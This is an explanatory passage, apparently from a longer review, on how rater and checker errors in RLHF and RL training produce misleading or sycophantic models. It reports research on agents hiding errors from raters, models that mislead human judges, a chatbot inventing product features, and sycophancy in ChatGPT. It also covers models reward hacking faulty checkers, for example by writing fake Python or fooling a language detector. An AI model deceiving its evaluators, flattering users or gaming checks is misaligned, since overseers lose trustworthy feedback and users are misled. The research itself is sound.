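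A more suspicious rater would fix the problem in this case. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, a silent log looks worse to them than an error message, and training selects the honest policy. But suspicion can also cause the other failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the rater thinks a silent log hides a failure 90% of the time.

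| What the agent does | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, training selects an installation that will probably fail, because the error message at least proves that the agent hid nothing. This overjustification loses 3.5 points.

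Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the policy that training selects must show at least one of these two failures. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that her beliefs don't change with the policy. The last assumption matters because a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would judge it correctly on average, even without watching it.

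### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Raters may also have all the evidence but too little time to go through it. In the best-known experiment on such raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The experiment is now old by the field's standards, and its models had only about 7 billion parameters.

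In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced each output. Each task used 250 questions.

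Humans did not rate outputs during training. For the passages, one reward model was trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
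|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it can't have risen because the model failed different questions. Raters' overall error rate also rose, from 31.3% to 45.7% for programs.

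The raters were still careful. They used the full three minutes on the passages with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs by the trained version (558 seconds against 540). But the trained version's wrong arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and raters accepted far fewer of its errors.

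### A replication that gave the reward model the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward correctness. The model being trained usually lacked the evidence too. The code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its typical length, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

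They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the general reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed the passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

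The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model did not have the story because human judges in an earlier study had not had it either. They reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument. They also found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun the programming experiment, the experiment with the task-specific reward, or the human study. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly ordinary training produces the effect.

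The replication changes what the passage experiments are evidence for. The 2024 paper presents them as a case of hurried raters, but the reward model in training was closer to the people watching the robot hand, because its input lacked the fact it needed. Wen and colleagues' measurements of real raters still show that people who have the passage can accept more wrong answers after such training. But the experiments are weak evidence that time pressure on raters would, by itself, lead training to that result.

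### Not shown, or not checked

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish a rater who lacks access to what happened from one who has access but can't evaluate it, such as someone who has every line of a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. The first rater makes a perceptual error, which only more information can fix. An extra hour with the robot video would not have revealed the gap between hand and ball. The second makes a decision error, or a mistake if she follows a wrong rule, and needs time, skill or a better procedure. If she were checking a program, for example, an extra hour might well reveal the bug.

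The two can be hard to tell apart using only labels, but an experiment with AI judges separates them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the ones it approved. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. The judge never saw the correct answers. After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy did not change.

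A panel did little better than the single judge. Zhou used three judges from different model families and counted an answer as approved only if all three approved it. The panel still approved 55% of the wrong answers in one training run and an average of 65% across three. In a smaller test, training the model against the panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. As with the camera, the judges' errors were not independent.

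Yet the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it had the information it needed to reject wrong answers. In a test on 128 problems, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer the whole time. The failure was therefore a decision error, and changing the procedure nearly eliminated it without adding any information.

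This remedy works only for judges that can do the task. When Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, committing to a solution first helped a model with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The mathematics setup also exaggerates the danger, because a model that is usually right makes few errors for a judge to approve. When reasoning was allowed, the gap between approval and accuracy was about 9 points instead of 74. Human raters might benefit from writing down an answer first, but Zhou did not test any, and doing so would not have helped the people watching the robot hand.

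A judge's false negatives, the correct answers it rejects, can also pass into a model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models learned from AI judges when to answer factual questions and when to decline. They declined 25.5 questions per 100 that they could have answered correctly, about as many as models trained with random rejections (26.6). But their refusals clustered in a way that an average error rate doesn't show. On the kinds of question where a judge most often rejected correct answers, the models it trained refused 7 to 11 percentage points more often than models trained with random rejections.

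### Showing raters more

OpenAI dealt with the grasping illusion by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters estimate depth. This simple fix addressed the cause, but someone had to notice the illusion first. The lines also would not help raters see other hidden problems, such as a crack on the far side of an object.

Automatic judges have similar blind spots. A judge of computer-using agents often sees only the instruction and the final screen, which may look the same whether or not the agent also deleted a file. One response is to give the judge tools. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes a judge of robot videos that can return to the original frames, enlarge parts of them and overlay the tracked motion of objects. This judge doesn't count approaching an object as success, so a hand hovering in front of a ball should score low.

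That judge also gives zero when it can't verify an essential part of the task. The rule removes the benefit of hiding a failure, but it makes the judge resemble the suspicious rater in Lang and colleagues' second case. If a robot can do the job either well out of view or badly in front of the camera, the rule favors doing it badly in front of the camera.

Raters cannot see outcomes that have not happened yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping chatbot that knows each product's features when the customer doesn't. They trained it on ratings from a larger language model playing the customer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

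In the alternative, the simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the customer then gives a rating. Any errors in the simulation don't depend on what the chatbot said, so raising false hopes doesn't improve its rating. The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

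| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The people who got the worse advice were just as satisfied with it at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. This evidence comes from an easy case, though, because the simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, and participants received answers the chatbots had generated in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages, as those of medical or career advice often do.

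### Correcting for what raters believed

If developers can't show raters more, they can try to interpret the ratings differently. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats the verdicts of a screen-based judge as noisy and corrects the reward for the judge's errors. Knowing the overall rate of false positives can correct the average reward, but it doesn't distinguish between two runs that end on the same screen when only one of them deleted the file.

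Modeling the rater's beliefs is more ambitious. Raters might praise the robot for holding its hand in front of the ball because they think it has grasped the ball. If the algorithm is given that belief, it can credit the praise to grasping and train the robot to grasp. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their software examples, giving the algorithm the exact beliefs of simulated raters. The standard method chose a wrong policy in all four. The corrected method chose the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck.

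The remaining failure was the CUDA example with 50% success and 50% suspicion. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Each kind is actually worth 11 points. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, rewards of 21 for success with errors suppressed and 1 for success with errors logged would produce the same choices. A system that learned those rewards would suppress errors. More comparisons of the same logs would never correct this, but showing the rater the agent's commands would.

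Developers also never know raters' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but only where no such ambiguity remains. The 2024 model also assumes that people hold a probability for every possible course of events, which they don't. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of a few features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and suggest using a large pretrained model to represent them. Their paper is theoretical, and they do not test such a system. The correction can also credit the wrong behavior if the assumed belief is wrong. Suppose the raters had noticed the gap and were praising the robot for getting close. An algorithm that assumed they saw a grasp would then attribute their praise to grasping.

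## Raters who prefer agreement to correction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she thinks it does. One answer agrees with her, and another explains that muscle can't become fat. A rater may read both answers carefully, know which one is true, and still choose the one that agrees because it sounds kinder. A model trained on many such choices can learn to endorse whatever users believe, which researchers call sycophancy.

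Unlike the people who watched the robot's hand, this rater has the information he needs but weighs it badly, which is a decision error. His errors also favor agreement instead of scattering as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training can turn a rater's slight bias toward agreement into a strong one in the model.

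### Training that stays near the base policy

Developers who train a model against a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, because the reward is less reliable for outputs unlike those that raters judged. For each request, training then maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained policy, base policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two policies. In this formula β stands for optimization strength, not for the rationality coefficient of the Boltzmann model. A high β makes the penalty small. The policy that solves this problem exactly gives each output y the probability

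P_trained(y) = P_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the output's reward and Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer earns 1 point more than every correcting one. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by e, or about 2.72, relative to correcting ones. Their share becomes

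0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) ≈ 40%

At β = 3 the multiplier is about 20, and the share rises to 83%. The table also shows a base policy that rarely agrees with the false belief, and a reward that doesn't favor either kind of answer.

| Optimization strength β | 20% agree at first, 1 extra point | 1% agree at first, 1 extra point | 20% agree at first, no extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 20% |
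| 2 | 65% | 7% | 20% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% | 20% |

A base policy that gives the correct answer high probability therefore offers some protection, but strong enough training overcomes it unless the policy has zero probability of agreeing with the falsehood.

### Which traits grow

The same reasoning covers any trait of an output, such as its length or its tone. If g measures the trait, Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes its average by

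Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the base policy's outputs. It is positive, and the trait grows, exactly when outputs with more of the trait tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, exp(β × r). The trait can grow without raters wanting it or even noticing it.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the trait's original share, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(β × r) for answers with and without it. In the example at β = 1, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points, which matches the rise from 20% to 40%.

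Under weak optimization pressure, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so a trait becomes more common if answers with it get a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, the answers with the highest rewards dominate. Suppose 20% of answers agree at first and each gets a reward of 1, while one in ten correcting answers is excellent and gets 5, and the rest get 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, so its share rises slightly as β increases from 0. Once β passes about 0.3, the excellent corrections push that share below 20%, and at β = 1 only 4% of answers agree.

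Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, has a similar rule. The trait's average changes by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of base outputs that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters here. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, even by a hair, the selected answer agrees unless all N drafts happen to correct the user. With 20% agreement in the base policy, that makes 59% agreement for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16.

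### From raters' choices to the reward

To find out when a learned reward will favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For the Bradley–Terry model, their bias statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, B equals the average reward for answers that agree minus the average reward for answers that correct. A positive B therefore means agreement will increase, at least under weak pressure.

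This bias favors whichever side the user is on. Raters might prefer an answer that praises a tax when the user likes the tax, and an answer that attacks it when the user doesn't. A dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides would still teach the model to agree with the user.

Balanced random errors don't create or reverse such a gap, but they can shrink it. If raters prefer corrections 88% of the time, flipping 10% of their answers shrinks the learned gap from 2 points to 1.4. Training at β = 1 would still reduce agreement from 20% to about 6%, compared with 3% without the flips.

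Counting wins can be misleading, because the logarithm gives lopsided judgments much more weight than close ones. Suppose raters narrowly prefer correction to most agreeing answers, choosing the correction 60% of the time. But a tenth of the agreeing answers are so charming that they win 99% of the time. Corrections still win 54% of all mixed pairs. A 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, however, and a 99% win rate to a gap of 4.6, so the statistic is

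B = 0.9 × (−0.41) + 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ +0.09

Agreement now has a higher average learned reward than correction, although raters chose correction more often. If all the corrections are equally good, training at β = 1 raises agreement from 20% to 72%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are charming ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reverse can also happen. Raters can prefer agreement in almost every comparison, yet its average reward can be lower than that of correction because it loses a few comparisons by a wide margin.

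The statistic is less reliable when raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, such as when some raters click without reading. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers where B is 0.32, which should mean that the reward favors agreement, but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07.

### Reward models that side with the user

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others challenged the chatbot's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it, then compared the average rewards of the two groups.

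All three reward models gave agreement the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts and correction the higher reward on the rest. The writing instructions could account for some of the differences in reward, since they may also have made the supportive answers sound more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one that asked for the chatbot's favorite color and suggested blue.

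The team then had a different language model answer the same prompts and chose among its answers by best-of-N selection. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with users more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. This matched the prediction, but the same reward model had sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the experiment mainly confirms how selection works. It doesn't measure the raters whose choices trained the reward model. In a separate comparison, a chatbot agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before.

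Newer reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the top model in a public ranking. It kept only questions where a model gave the correct answer its highest reward, then added a suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
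| Skywork-Llama-8B (the leader) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

An error-free reward model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the right. AllenAI-Llama-8B came closest to simple deference, because it accepted nearly all correct suggestions and most wrong ones. DeBERTa accepted only 60% of correct suggestions, so its result probably reflects general unreliability as well as a preference for agreement.

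### How strongly raters prefer agreement

The idea that raters cause this behavior goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which examined the reward model for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a plain truthful one 95% of the time. It usually scored truthful answers above sycophantic ones when the truthful answers were also written to be helpful, but on the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the helpful truthful answers, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no view to defend unless they shared those beliefs.

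A much larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found only a weak preference for agreement in three public datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. On a sample of 299 answers, its grades matched those of the majority of human labelers 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

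| Dataset | Who compares the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing the more helpful answer as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is justified, because raters often choose an answer that agrees with a user who is right. The authors think that even these choices could teach a model to link agreement with reward more broadly. Chatbot Arena shows the clearest harmful preference for agreement, especially on invalid moral claims. Its overall gap rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was. In HH-RLHF, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

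*ELEPHANT* (2025) likewise found a mixed pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

A weak preference for agreement can still matter after training. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the comparisons where the answers differed in agreeableness, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. If the same gap applied to agreement with false beliefs, optimization at a strength of 3 would raise that agreement from 20% to 42%. This is only an illustration, since the gap on false claims varies so much between datasets.

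Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters should favor agreement most when they judge answers to their own requests, because they are likely to hold the beliefs those requests express. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture, but the larger overall gap in HH-RLHF does not. The datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so a proper test would have two groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers.

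Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. They trained one small Llama model using scoring instructions that stressed these values and another using instructions that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the second. They also found that, without any further training, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

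### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the user's belief is false and the answer agrees with it:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if this is negative. As before, M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(β × r), here for agreeing and correcting answers. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the policy that training would otherwise have produced. The correction therefore preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from the reward, but it doesn't reduce agreement below its original level.

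In the example with 1 extra point for agreement, λ is 1 and the share of agreeing answers stays at 20%. With the charming answers, λ must be 2.35 at β = 1, although the average gap is only 0.09. A developer who subtracted only the average gap would fix almost none of the problem.

The method depends on a detector that recognizes agreement, and on knowing which beliefs are false. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the endorsement is implied. In the first example, at a strength of 3, the missed answers keep their extra point and their weight still grows twentyfold. Agreement rises to 42%, and about 70% of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses, so the model has mainly learned to agree less openly.

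Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a signal read from the reward model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues tried a related method, removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that best separated agreement from disagreement. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. The method worked much better for biases about length and expressions of uncertainty.

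### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known example of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

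The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The people who press these buttons have usually written the request themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest lean toward agreement in that case.

A modest change in the weights can switch training from rewarding correction to rewarding agreement. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for correction and the users' ratings are 2 points higher for agreement. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the combined reward is 0.4 points higher for correction. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points higher for agreement. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and noted that each change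 had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not reveal the problem. None of them measured sycophancy, and the results of the automatic tests were good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version, but such trials rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they reward agreeable answers much as the training did. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behavior block future releases even when test results are good.

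### Goblins in the reward

OpenAI's more recent *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that nobody was trying to reward. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses.

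One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Creature words spread because they happened to go with high reward, which is the covariance condition. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an AI judge produced the reward, so the case is evidence about amplification but not about human raters.

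The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where the reward had never applied. The formula for the trained policy doesn't account for this because it treats each request separately. A real model uses the same network for every request, and OpenAI had reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and learned the habit too.

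### An error or a preference

Users who give a flattering answer a thumbs-up may be accurately reporting what they like. Whether that is an error depends on what they were supposed to judge. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, each with different consequences for a rater who chooses a false but agreeable answer.

| Role | What raters are asked | Status of a vote for a false but agreeable answer |
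|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developers | Which answer the developers would choose | An error if the developers would have chosen the correction |
| Source of evidence | What is true, or what the public thinks | An error about the truth, but possibly an accurate report of public taste |
| Authority | What the system should do | A decision that gives developers a reason to follow it, even if they disagree |

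Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has authority merely because a developer hired her. Raters would have to be a random or representative group, and the developer would have to accept their decisions. People who happen to press a rating button in ChatGPT meet neither condition. If these users are treated as an extension of the developers, they erred by favoring sycophantic answers, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. But nobody had asked them to apply those rules.

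Some people who prefer agreement may also misjudge what they are getting. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, while others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot left people 25–62% more convinced that they were right and 10–28% less willing to make amends than a chatbot that disapproved of what they had done.

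Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, and often described the chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Someone who wants an impartial opinion and mistakes flattery for one has made an error by her own standard, unlike someone who wanted comfort and received it. The ratings don't distinguish between these cases, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether participants would change their ratings if they learned that the chatbot was built to take their side.

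Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing the right role for each. Developers could ask qualified raters whether an answer is true, and a representative group whether its tone is acceptable. A rater who finds the answer about muscle and fat kind but false could then report both judgments, and developers could decide how much each should count. Separate questions wouldn't help if the rater also believes that muscle turns into fat, because he would mark the agreeable answer as true.

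## An automatic checker that errs by rule

People don't apply a false belief with perfect consistency. A rater who thinks muscle turns into fat may misread a question or change his mind halfway through a session. If he writes the belief into an automatic checker, the program applies it to every relevant answer throughout training.

The faulty rules in real checkers are usually more mundane. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and describes a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more, probably because its developer allowed an error of one part in 10,000.

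Rule-based mathematics checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, according to the survey, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers, and 42–65% on general science questions. Software tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for one set of programming problems passed 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

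### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how such errors affect training. They trained Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion) to add and subtract a few decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a task for which a correct checker is easy to write. When the checker made no errors, both models went from near 20% correct to about 90% within 500 training steps. The researchers then added errors to the checker.

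A checker's errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a checker that reverses one verdict in five, chosen at random, makes random errors. Errors are systematic if that chance also depends on the question or on something else in the answer, as when a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

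For each question, the model writes four answers, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

A = (reward − average reward of the four) / (standard deviation of the four rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

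### From delay to collapse

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In the ideal case, the checker is effectively correct. In delayed training, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of that level, and in a collapse, it eventually falls. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

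| What the checker does wrong | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
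| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Some of these results may be worse than a delay. When the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random, the model finished 13.5 points below the ideal run, and the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap.

Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the models stopped using it. Egashira and colleagues tested a more extreme checker, which rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-detection program err. Both then learned arithmetic. However, a model can't avoid every false negative by changing how it writes. If a checker rejects all answers to geometry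 questions, the model gets no useful signal on geometry.

Accepting near misses caused a plateau because the models soon learned to get close to the right answer. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all advantages were zero and learning stalled. Qwen's plateau reflects less learning than it seems to, because lowering the untrained model's sampling temperature to 0.6 alone raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

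### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both models changed their usual answers beyond adding the rewarded word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up result. On the example above, a model trained to say "python" had no way to run the code it wrote and gave −33.054, while the correct answer is 79.637.

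To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t, such as a word:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A* is the advantage an answer would have under a correct checker. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and five are right. The mean and standard deviation of the correct reward are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Four answers contain "Certainly", and three of those are right. Four others contain "python", and only one of those is right.

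C("Certainly") = (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5

C("python") = (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5

If the checker accepts every answer that contains the trigger, training will favor the trigger until most answers contain it. If answers with and without the trigger each stay as accurate as they were, the model's accuracy would rise from 50% to 75% with "Certainly" and fall to 25% with "python". Accuracy can fall further because the checker no longer rewards right answers more than wrong ones. Both words spread because they are correlated with high reward, the same covariance condition that applies to agreement with users. Conditional advantage indicates how accuracy changes as they spread.

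The researchers tested the idea by training OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
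| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common at first, and the model learned arithmetic without it. This is probably because correct answers spread faster than the rare phrase, and once most answers are right, adding the phrase earns little extra reward.

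The effect of a faulty rule therefore depends on the model as well as the checker. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" rule did not harm it. The same model collapsed under most of the near-miss rules, which had only stalled the other models. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so those rules put little pressure on it to improve.

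### A smaller error that does more harm

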